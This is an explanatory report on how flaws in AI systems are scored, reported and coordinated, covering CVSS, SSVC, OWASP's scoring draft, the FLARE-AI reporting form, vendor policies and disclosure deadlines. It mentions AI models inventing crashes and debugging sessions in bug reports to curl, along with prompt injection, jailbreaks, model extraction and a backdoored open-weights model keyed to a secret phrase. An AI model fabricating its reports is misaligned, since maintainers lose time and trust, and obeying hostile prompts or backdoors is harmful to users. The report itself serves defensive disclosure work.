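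For the PyTorch flaw, CISA added three answers to the CVE record on 18 April 2025: no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. The answer about automation depends on the same assumption as "no user interaction" in CVSS, since an attacker can't automate an employee's decision to load a file. CISA can't say how much the retailer depends on the affected server, so the retailer has to add that itself.

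CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft of an SSVC table for AI agents. Its inputs are the state of exploitation, how much autonomy the agent has, and how much damage a compromise could do to the organisation. The table below applies it to two versions of the retailer's chatbot. One only answers questions (a "copilot" in CERT/CC's terms), and the other issues refunds by itself (a "specialist"). A compromise of either would affect a major business function.

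| Exploitation of the PyTorch flaw | Chatbot that answers questions | Chatbot that issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| None known | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Public demonstration | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Active attacks | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

"Scheduled" means at the next regular maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means sooner than that. Fluid Attacks' vector records a proof of concept, so the middle row probably applies now. The CVSS base score is the same in all six cells.

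This case exposes a weakness in the draft. CERT/CC defines a copilot as an agent without the right to execute code, but someone who exploits the PyTorch flaw runs code on the server regardless of what the chatbot is allowed to do. For a flaw in the underlying software, the server's permissions matter more than the agent's autonomy. The question about autonomy makes more sense for prompt injection, where the attacker can use only the powers the agent already has.

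The retailer would start in the bottom row for the tampered Ultralytics releases, because any machine that ran them had already been attacked. "Out-of-cycle" would be too slow, even for the simpler chatbot.

CVE records rarely include SSVC answers unless CISA adds them. The CVE Program notes that CNAs don't commonly provide these answers, and it recommends that the AI companies in its pilot have their models attempt the SSVC analysis where practical.

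### Why CVSS fits PoisonGPT badly

The same formula applies to PoisonGPT. Its exploitability is 2.84, because an attacker can publish the model on a public website without special access, but the victim has to download it. The model leaks no data and interrupts no service, so its impact depends only on integrity. A planted falsehood about the Moon landing could count as no integrity loss, a low loss or a high loss, giving a score of 0, 4.3 or 6.5. CVSS has no rule for choosing between these scores, because its definitions concern altered data and systems, and here the system gives a wrong answer exactly as its weights determine.

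The harm also depends on what people use the model for. CVSS 3.1 can partly account for this through its environmental score, in which users state how important integrity is to them. If the planted falsehood counts as a high loss of integrity, a user with a high integrity requirement gets 8.3 and a user with a low one gets 4.7. But each user has to make that adjustment, and the publisher of a record for a general-purpose model doesn't know who the users are. The formula would also give the same score to a wrong drug dose and a false claim about an astronaut, although the wrong dose would be worse in the same hospital.

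Findings about model behaviour often involve chance, which CVSS barely represents. If a hostile prompt succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, an attacker who tries it 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. A customer who sends the same prompt by accident has a 5% chance of triggering the failure each time. A useful record would give the measured success rate and the number of trials so that readers can apply them to their own situation.

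There may also be no fixed version to install, so *AI/LLM Triage*, an unofficial SSVC tree, includes outcomes such as retraining the model, adding guardrails and cleaning prompts.

Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* proposes that each organisation rate such findings by outcome, considering the product, its audience and the worst harm to its customers. Intigriti runs programmes in which companies pay people for reporting flaws, so it needs a scale for setting payments. The proposal suits a single company well, but it wouldn't give the public a shared severity rating, because two companies could correctly give the same model different ratings.

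### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, also called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

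The factor sum adds the scores for ten properties, including autonomy, tool access, memory and self-modification, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's ten worked examples, a compromised open-source library, has the same CVSS vector as the PyTorch flaw. Its factor sum is 6.5, so the uplift is 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.44 and the score rises from 9.3 to 9.7. A system with none of the ten properties would stay at 9.3, and one with all of them would reach 10.0. All of these scores are critical, and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so the calculation adds nothing to a decision about the PyTorch flaw.

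Three of the ten examples are rated critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS, and none is rated below high. A scale that puts everything near the top does little to help someone choose what to fix first. OWASP wrote the examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores for ordinary findings might vary more.

Other values give odd results. A harmless bug with a CVSS score of 0, in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5, scores 6.3 (10 × 0.65 × 0.97), so the formula can produce a medium severity rating from the agent's design alone. Strong safeguards cap every score at 6.7, so even a flaw that would otherwise score 10 is rated medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 behind this cap provisional and invites data to correct it. The threat multiplier is also almost the same for a demonstration as for real attacks, although figures from Expel and Empirical Security suggest that the gap between them is large.

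The most useful part of AIVSS is the amount it adds to the CVSS score, considered on its own. In OWASP's example of an attacker who gradually changes an assistant's goals, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1. The increase comes from the agent's properties, including its long-term memory, its reliance on natural language and its freedom to change its own goals. OWASP concludes that the operator should restrict the agent before working on a patch, which is good advice whatever the exact score. OWASP is also working on an SSVC version, which looks more promising because it would lead directly to an action.

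### AIVEX and safety context

SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat* interviews the model's author, the independent researcher Devashri Datta. Datta compares a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in a back-office dashboard with a 5.2 flaw in the sensors of a delivery robot that works among the public. Anyone who sorts by CVSS will repair the dashboard first, though the robot could injure someone.

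Datta proposes that people first add four kinds of context to a vulnerability: whether the component has a safety function, which stage of the AI life cycle is affected, how serious the real-world consequences would be, and how exploitable the flaw is where the product runs. AIVEX, a proposed extension to VEX statements, then stores this context in machine-readable form, with results such as "remediate now", "defer" or "monitor".

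The robot example is persuasive, but only as an argument against sorting by base score alone. CVSS 4.0 already lets users record a risk of injury, and SSVC can account for public well-being. AIVEX's more distinctive contribution is its fields for a model's origin and the affected stage of its life cycle, which neither scheme has. PoisonGPT would fit these fields well.

SecurityWeek's account doesn't include a rule for combining the four kinds of context or a test of whether two people would reach the same priority. Datta says that one software company is about to ship the context layer, that another is working on it, and that the group behind the VEX format is considering AIVEX. Adoption would show that companies find the fields convenient. Showing that the priorities are better would require comparing them with what attackers later exploited, as Empirical Security does for EPSS. That comparison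 would be slow because safety failures in robots are still rare.

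## Writing the report and finding who should receive it

Whoever finds a flaw has to write a report that someone can act on and work out who should receive it. Both tasks are harder for AI than for ordinary software, because a model may misbehave only some of the time, and the same flaw may affect a dozen suppliers who don't share reports with each other.

### What the recipient needs

The table compares a report on the PyTorch flaw with one on the retailer's chatbot. Suppose a certain wording makes the chatbot promise refunds that the retailer doesn't give.

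| Item | PyTorch loading flaw | Chatbot that promises false refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Component | PyTorch, with every version tested | The retailer's chatbot and, if known, the model's name and dated version |
| File hash | Hash of the test file | None, unless the finder has the weights |
| Access route | The loading function, with `weights_only=True` | Website, app or programming interface, and any special mode |
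| Steps | A harmless test file and the code that loads it | The full conversation, the settings and the time of each attempt |
| Success rate | Normally every attempt | Successes, attempts and the rule for counting a success |
| Impact | An attacker can run commands on the machine | Shoppers rely on false promises |
| Others likely affected | vLLM, Debian, Red Hat | Other products built on the same model |
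| Disclosure plans | Who already knows, and when the finder intends to publish | The same |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes matter most for tampered packages and models, because a bad copy can have the same name as a good one. With a rented model, the finder has no file to hash and sometimes no version number. The best substitute is the time of each attempt, which the provider can use to look up which model was running.

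Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied AI reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box. Developers told them this was too little information. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Some developers also wanted a session identifier so they could find the conversation in their logs.

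Since the cause is often impossible to establish from outside, a report should separate what happened from any guess about why. If the retailer's model is available to the public, the finder can easily test it by sending the same message directly to the model instead of through the retailer's website. If the false promise appears only on the website, the retailer probably has something to fix.

### Success rates and model settings

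In March 2025, 34 authors proposed a standard AI flaw report, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The template covers the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and tags that help the recipient set priorities. Most of these fields come from software security. The main addition, for flaws in a system's output, is a measure of how often the bad output appears.

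Some companies now set a minimum success rate for reported attacks. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a programme that pays for reports, covers text that hijacks a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. If a finder succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the true rate could easily be below the threshold. With 120 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Each attempt should start a new conversation, since an attack that has already worked in a conversation may be more likely to work there again.

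A recipient may fail to reproduce a flaw that rarely succeeds. If a prompt triggers the failure 5% of the time, a recipient who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it and may close the report. If the report gives the rate, the recipient can calculate that about 59 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The finder should also say how many other prompts failed. Someone who tries 50 wordings and reports the most successful one will probably overstate its success rate, because it was selected partly by luck. Measuring the rate on new attempts with the same wording corrects for this.

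The report should also include the model's settings, such as the temperature (how random its word choices are), the developer's instructions, the tools it could call and any information kept from earlier conversations. Shoppers on the retailer's website can't see most of these settings and should write "unknown" for any they can't see.

A well-written report is no longer good evidence that anyone tested anything. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in which an AI model had invented the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session. Stenberg stopped paying bounties in February 2026. The reports later became much better but kept coming in large numbers, and many described ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and few include a fix. A small test that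 the recipient can run is therefore more useful than several pages of explanation.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google). The other eight belong to CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE ATLAS, the AI Vulnerability Database, Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme, the AI Incident Database, the incident repository AIAAIC and the OECD. The OECD system is a framework that some governments use among themselves, not a form open to the public.

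The longest form, MITRE's, has 53 fields, and the shortest, which OpenAI runs through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, has 7. Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a route to publication, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were 14 academic researchers and nine people from AI developers. From the comparison and the consultation they identified five design problems:

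- Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- Scope is unclear and categories don't match. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme, and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.
- Forms collect different information and often omit what the recipient needs. Only CERT/CC's and Google's ask whether the finder has already published or is about to.
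- Reports rarely travel. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- Few systems explain what to do when the evidence itself is illegal to possess, as with child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic.

Security researchers warned that too many required questions would discourage people from filing reports, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce each case. Anonymity also involves a trade-off, since it protects the finder but makes follow-up questions difficult. Longpre and Appel recommend an interface that lets an anonymous finder keep corresponding with the company, which an ordinary email address doesn't provide.

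### FLARE-AI's eight-step form

Longpre and colleagues then built their own open-source system, FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). Its form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, six of them required.

Step 1 of the form has three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, so that nobody distributes illegal material by reporting it. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The PyTorch flaw would have counted as a vulnerability, because an attacker could use it but nobody was known to have suffered harm.

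In step 2, the finder names the affected system and can add contact details. In the middle steps, the finder describes the kind of harm, its severity, what happened, how to reproduce it, which of the company's policies it may violate, and when they plan to publish. Questions about an attacker's methods appear only if malicious use is possible. The form has separate ratings for harm to an individual and harm to society, because academics pointed out that a fault such as subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions of conversations.

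In step 8 the finder downloads the report as a structured data file and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the earlier answers. If the report names a model, for example, the list includes its developer, along with relevant coordinators and incident databases. One submission can go to all of them, by email or through a direct connection between computer systems, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the format a recipient uses. The finder can also keep the file without sending it to anyone.

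The finder should check any automatically suggested recipients, because each extra person or organization told about an unfixed vulnerability could leak it. FLARE-AI's design reduces this risk by giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

A report on a structured form can still be imprecise, as FLARE-AI's own example shows. The example describes an attack that extracted part of the weights of OpenAI's models. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, although the complete matrices came from two other models, ada and babbage. The answer to whether harm had occurred is "yes", although researchers discovered the flaw by testing, and the number of trials is missing. OpenAI would still receive the report, but its engineers might investigate the wrong model first.

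### Use since launch, and the limits of the evidence

FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more of form-filling. But at launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. It has a working connection to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The project does not appear to have published figures on how many reports people have filed or how many flaws suppliers have fixed as a result.

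The consultation is good evidence of what experts want from a form, but it can't show that FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up assessment or improves coordination. Longpre and colleagues leave all three for future research. The closest thing to a trial was having security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to improvements, such as an "unknown" option, but nobody compared the results with those from another form. A better test would randomly assign people to report the same flaws using either FLARE-AI or an existing form, then measure how long they took and whether recipients could reproduce the flaws.

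The people consulted came mainly from North America and Europe, and many worked for organisations that also helped to write the study. The list of those consulted includes the model hub Hugging Face but no package registry. For now, FLARE-AI is better suited to reporting a chatbot's bad answer than a malicious Python package. Longpre and colleagues say it still has to be extended to handle supply chain flaws, which spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or connections to other services.

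Outside opinion has been favourable but cautious. In Knight (2026), *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which organises tests of AI systems, warns that such schemes can attract many trivial reports and need a credible organisation behind them. A bill announced in the US Congress in June 2026 could provide one by requiring NIST to develop standards for AI flaw reporting and run a central database.

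### Which AI companies accept reports

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address or similar channel.

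Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The table counts how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of finding | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
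| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but it is fairly clear that companies accept findings that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property, and tend to exclude complaints about what a model says. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Eight companies excluded findings without a demonstrated impact, seven excluded expected model behaviour and five excluded results that nobody could reproduce. A finder can answer the objections about impact and reproducibility in advance with a concrete example of harm and a measured success rate.

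Some companies accept excluded findings about model behaviour through a separate channel, without paying for them. OpenAI's safety and security teams may also pass reports to each other.

Piao and colleagues call 46 companies proactive because they explain how to report AI flaws. They call 115 silent and 103 restrictive, and most of the restrictive companies have no reporting channel. At least 20 companies revised what they said about AI in 2024, so a finder should read the current version of a policy. The study covers commercial vendors, so it provides little information about the volunteers who maintain many AI libraries or the strangers who upload models to hubs.

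### Legal protection for good-faith research

Testing someone else's AI system can break its terms of service, which often prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. Sending the same prompt 200 times may count as either. The company could sue the researcher or end the research by closing the researcher's account.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Roughly one in five of all 264 companies made it.

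The March 2025 proposal includes wording that companies can adopt, under which they would not take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken their rules of engagement. Those rules would require researchers to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the proposal also covers technical safe harbours, which protect researchers from punitive account bans. Protection from bans matters more for a hosted AI model than for a downloaded library such as PyTorch, because nobody can test a hosted model without access to the provider's servers.

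Companies have reasons to hesitate before making broad promises to researchers. A researcher testing a jailbreak and a criminal using one may send identical messages, so a broad promise could make it harder to block real attackers. A researcher who extracts a model's weights holds some of the company's most valuable property. Companies may also fear that a promise would invite thousands of complaints about behaviour they can't fix. Clear rules can deal with most of the first two problems, for example by requiring researchers to register an account for testing and to stop as soon as they have enough evidence, but they do much less to limit the number of reports.

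A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, not prosecutors or other companies in the supply chain. If a researcher tests the retailer's chatbot, a promise from the model's provider doesn't stop the retailer or its cloud company from objecting. The researcher therefore needs permission from each company whose systems the test will touch, or a copy of the software to test on their own machine.

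### Where to send the three cases

The best first recipient is whoever can repair or remove the faulty component. To find a company's reporting channel, a finder can search the same places as Piao and colleagues. They first looked for a `security.txt` file, a standard page on which websites publish their security contacts. They then searched the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and finally the open web and the company's own site. An open-source project often puts its reporting instructions in a security policy alongside its code. FLARE-AI's resources page explains when to use each of 15 reporting systems. If these channels fail, a finder can report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

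| Finding | First recipient | Who else needs to know | Private at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: PyTorch loading flaw | PyTorch's maintainers | Suppliers whose products contain PyTorch | Yes |
| B1: Ultralytics build flaw | Ultralytics | Other projects that use the same build code, if any | Yes |
| B2: tampered Ultralytics releases | PyPI and Ultralytics | Everyone who installed them | No |
| C: PoisonGPT | Hugging Face | EleutherAI and anyone who downloaded the model | No |

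The PyTorch flaw called for a private report rather than a post on the project's public issue tracker. The report should list vLLM and other products likely to be affected, but the finder doesn't need to write to each product's developers, because PyTorch's maintainers or a coordinator can contact them with the fix. Hugging Face can't repair the library, but a report to it becomes useful if the finder discovers a malicious model file on its site that exploits the flaw.

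A report on the tampered Ultralytics releases needed to go to PyPI and Ultralytics at the same time. PyPI could stop new downloads, and Ultralytics could repair its publishing process and revoke the stolen access token. Writing to Ultralytics alone would have been risky, since an attacker who can publish under a project's name may also control its accounts. The report should give the exact version and the hash of each tampered file, because one release on PyPI can contain several files. The most useful evidence was the mismatch that one user found between the PyPI files and the GitHub code.

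The report on PoisonGPT belonged with Hugging Face, which could take the model down, while EleutherAI could warn its users about the imitation of its model. The report should include the full repository name, the hash of the weights, and the answers that the original and the imitation gave to the same questions under the same settings. The hash is especially important because anyone could upload the same file again under a different name.

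A shopper who got the false answer from the retailer's chatbot could not tell which weights produced it and could report it only to the retailer. The retailer's staff could then compare the hash of their file with that of EleutherAI's original. A mismatch would give them a reason to ask both models the Moon landing question before contacting Hugging Face, but it would not prove tampering, because converting a model to another format also changes its hash.

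## Coordinating the fix and the date of publication

After a report arrives, the supplier has to confirm the flaw, repair it and agree with the finder on when to disclose it publicly. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers the supplier's dealings with outsiders, from receiving reports to publishing advisories, and another, ISO/IEC 30111, covers checking and repairing the flaw inside the company. This process suits a library such as PyTorch better than it suits a model, because a model may still have no fix when the agreed date arrives.

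### Who does what

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adapts its steps from ISO/IEC 30111 and assigns tasks to each role. The table summarizes these steps and tasks.

| Step | Finder | Supplier | Coordinator, if involved | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Sends the report | Receives it | Receives it | – |
| Validation | – | Confirms the flaw and ranks it against other work | Does the same | – |
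| Remedy | Confirms that the fix works | Prepares a patch or workaround | Keeps several suppliers in step | – |
| Advisory and publication | May publish an account | Publishes an advisory | Publishes an advisory | Reads the advisory |
| Follow-up | – | Deals with problems that users report | – | Installs the fix and reports problems |

According to CERT/CC, everyone involved in disclosing a vulnerability keeps asking what they should do and who else needs to know. The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell, which is usually well after the patch comes out.

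The Ultralytics build flaw came back ten days after it was fixed, which shows why fixes need follow-up. An automated test for the flaw would probably have caught its return.

Suppliers can prepare before any report arrives. NCSC-UK, Britain's cyber security centre, and its partner agencies advise them to start with a public policy that explains how they sort reports and fix vulnerabilities. When a report falls outside the policy, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends that the supplier fix the problem anyway if it can, or redirect the finder to the supplier of the faulty library.

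### Why not publish at once, or never?

A supplier could keep a flaw secret permanently. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists the usual motives, including protecting trade secrets, avoiding bad publicity and hoping that attackers won't find the flaw. Nobody knows how well this works, because the cases are hidden. In private disclosure, the supplier fixes the flaw and tells only its customers. That could work for a company that licenses a model to twenty banks, but PyTorch's maintainers have no list of everyone who has downloaded it.

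Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability, typically with code that demonstrates the attack, and sometimes before the supplier knows about it. Its supporters argue that this lets users defend themselves and press the supplier to act, and lets other researchers check the finding. But attackers get the same information and may be able to use it before a fix is available.

Coordinated disclosure delays publication until users can act on it. The drawback is that users don't know about the vulnerability in the meantime, even if they could have protected themselves by switching off a feature.

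Some finders announce that a vulnerability exists before they publish its details. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, began a trial in which it announced each report within about a week of making it. The announcement would name the supplier, the product and the deadline, but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises against such hints ("Don't tease") because a skilled person who knows that a certain feature has a vulnerability can often find it. Project Zero's hints are vaguer because they name a product rather than a feature, but that difference will matter less as AI tools make it easier to search a whole product.

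### How long an embargo lasts

A deadline limits how long a supplier can delay. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the publication deadline at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC argues that without responsible publication, frustrated researchers would publish the information themselves to force suppliers to act. It won't set a shorter deadline because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and because announcing a flaw that nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety.

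Two influential finders changed their deadlines in November 2026. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced Project Zero's new schedule, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. The Anthropic policy covers vulnerabilities that Anthropic finds in other people's software.

| Finder or coordinator | Normal deadline | If attackers are exploiting the flaw | Extra time |
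|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually sooner, with no fixed number | For hard changes, such as a change to a technical standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | A separate Google policy applies | Rare exceptions |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | 14 days on request, if the supplier is making progress |

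None of these numbers comes from a calculation. FIRST, the incident response association, recommends no set deadline in its guidelines for cases with many parties, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. CERT/CC answers "It depends" to the question of how long is long enough.

The strongest reason to publish early is evidence of an attack. Silence then protects only the attackers, so CERT/CC tells everyone involved to be ready to end the embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have. Even a statement that the supplier is working on the problem helps users decide what to do. There are also good reasons to wait, such as when the supplier is making honest progress, critical infrastructure is in danger, or someone discovers late that another important product depends on the faulty part.

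Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. Anthropic gives suppliers less time for serious flaws. A long period of secrecy is more dangerous when the flaw is serious, but so is publishing before there is a fix, so severity alone doesn't determine the date. Anthropic's rule makes sense mainly if suppliers work faster on serious flaws, as most do.

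### When the supplier is silent

While a supplier is working on a fix, the finder has good reason to wait, since publishing early would expose the people the fix is meant to protect. If the supplier stops answering, waiting may achieve nothing. The finder can then publish or bring in a coordinator, and the supplier risks having the flaw announced before a patch is ready.

CERT/CC considers a supplier non-responsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and the agreed date has passed. If the finder and supplier never agreed on a date, the finder should wait until six weeks after the supplier's last response. A finder who decides to publish should send the supplier a copy a few days beforehand. If the supplier reviews the report and declines to act, the finder is immediately released from any implied obligation.

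Researchers also tell each other how suppliers treat them. If a supplier is known for ignoring or threatening researchers, the next one to find a vulnerability may publish it without telling the supplier first.

If CERT/CC accepts a finder's request for help, it plans to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the supplier, unless it negotiates another date with the finder. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* adds that if the supplier never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream suppliers before publishing. Such a warning is especially useful for AI libraries with one or two volunteer maintainers, because a company that builds on the library may be able to disable the faulty function without the maintainers' help.

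Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30 days previously. The recipient could be on holiday for that long, but contacting a coordinator only brings in help and doesn't publish anything.

### Many suppliers at once

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls a supply chain vertical when one supplier writes the fix and others build it into their products. The PyTorch flaw affected a chain of this kind, so PyTorch's maintainers needed to know first. Debian and vLLM could do little until PyTorch had a fix.

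In a horizontal supply chain, several suppliers have made the same mistake and each must write its own fix. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 Android apps that handled encrypted connections unsafely, partly because their programmers had repeated the same errors. Developers could similarly copy an unsafe example from a popular tutorial on loading models.

It is hard to keep a secret among so many parties. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* supposes that each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, so the chance that at least one of N parties leaks is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows quickly, as N(N − 1)/2, but a coordinator who speaks to each party separately needs only N conversations.

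| Parties told | Chance of at least one leak | Pairs of parties | Conversations through a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| 1,643 | 81% | 1,348,903 | 1,643 |

The last row uses the number of suppliers that CERT/CC notified about the 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging library. CERT/CC is fairly sure that it missed some. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the true risk also depends on how long the secret must be kept and how many employees each supplier tells.

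CERT/CC recommends shorter embargoes for larger cases, even though these usually take longer to fix, but warns against rushing out a faulty patch. Telling people in stages, starting with whoever writes the fix, can limit the risk of a leak. Cloud companies sometimes hear early because they can block an attack before the patch is ready, but then somebody has to justify telling one company and not its competitor.

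Many downstream suppliers are also unknown. PyTorch's maintainers can't privately warn a start-up they have never heard of, so publication may be the only way to reach it. CERT/CC treats a large number of unknown users as another reason for a short embargo.

Private sharing has nevertheless been spreading. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations a powerful model for finding vulnerabilities, now lets partners share findings outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. This lets defenders such as banks act sooner, but each additional recipient could leak the findings.

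A finder can have reason to call a coordinator even when few suppliers are affected. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists inexperience, lack of time, threats to major infrastructure, and disputes over whether a flaw is real or when to publish it. Coordinators have limited staff, and CERT/CC sometimes declines a case.

### A dated example: the PyTorch flaw

| Date | Event | Days since the fix |
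|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | PyTorch's maintainers release version 2.6.0, which contains the fix | 0 |
| 8 April 2025 | GitHub reserves the CVE identifier | 69 |
| 18 April 2025 | GitHub publishes the CVE record | 79 |

The fix came first, as coordinated disclosure intends, so users had a safe version to install when the record appeared. The 79-day gap is harder to defend. PyTorch is open source, so during that time anyone could compare the new code with the old and look for the mistake, while users who upgraded only in response to security warnings had no reason to hurry. Version 2.6.0 contained many other changes, which would have made the fix harder to spot. The dates don't show whether the maintainers knew in January that the change closed a security hole. If they did, they should have published the advisory with the release.

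### Where the process fails for models

Most of CERT/CC's advice predates the current AI industry. Its list of common difficulties began with a study of connected devices in 2014 and 2015. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* concludes that many of them also affect AI and machine-learning systems, which suggests that AI does not need an entirely new approach.

Two of CERT/CC's AI cases show some of the ways coordination differs for AI. In 2019 it published a note about a way to fool the malware detector made by the security company Cylance, but the finding never received a CVE identifier, as *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* recounts. Its 2025 note on jailbreaks in eight chatbot services includes DeepSeek's dissent. CERT/CC could publish both notes without everyone agreeing on what kind of problem each described, but it couldn't give readers of the jailbreak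 note a fixed version to look for.

CERT/CC doesn't require a patch before publishing, so an advisory can go out without one, but deciding what to include is difficult. If the retailer's chatbot obeys a hostile prompt and nobody can reliably prevent this, publishing the prompt helps attackers more than shoppers. A better option would be a limited disclosure that leaves out the prompt. It could name the affected model, give the measured success rate and tell companies to require human approval for refunds.

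Sometimes the quickest fix is a change outside the model. Researchers found they could build a copy of a model used in Proofpoint's email security system by studying the scores it gave to messages. The mitigation involved limiting the information the system returned, which takes much less time than training a new model.

Other problems need retraining, a change to the model's design or a narrower purpose, and these fixes are harder to verify than a corrected line of code. To show that a false promise no longer appears in 5% of conversations, the finder would need 59 attempts in which it never appears, the same number as for reproducing it. Retraining can also change answers on unrelated subjects, so the supplier has to repeat its other tests.

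Once the provider of a hosted model has replaced it, outsiders can no longer reproduce the original problem, whereas anyone can reinstall an old version of PyTorch to check a claim about it. The finder should therefore save complete conversations before reporting. It would also help if providers kept the old model available to a coordinator until any dispute was over.

Nobody can recall copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, as with PoisonGPT. If the weights contain a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase, publishing the phrase would let anyone exploit every remaining copy. The advisory should instead give the file's hash and tell people to stop using the file. Researchers who need the phrase to test altered copies could get it privately, though it would probably leak eventually.

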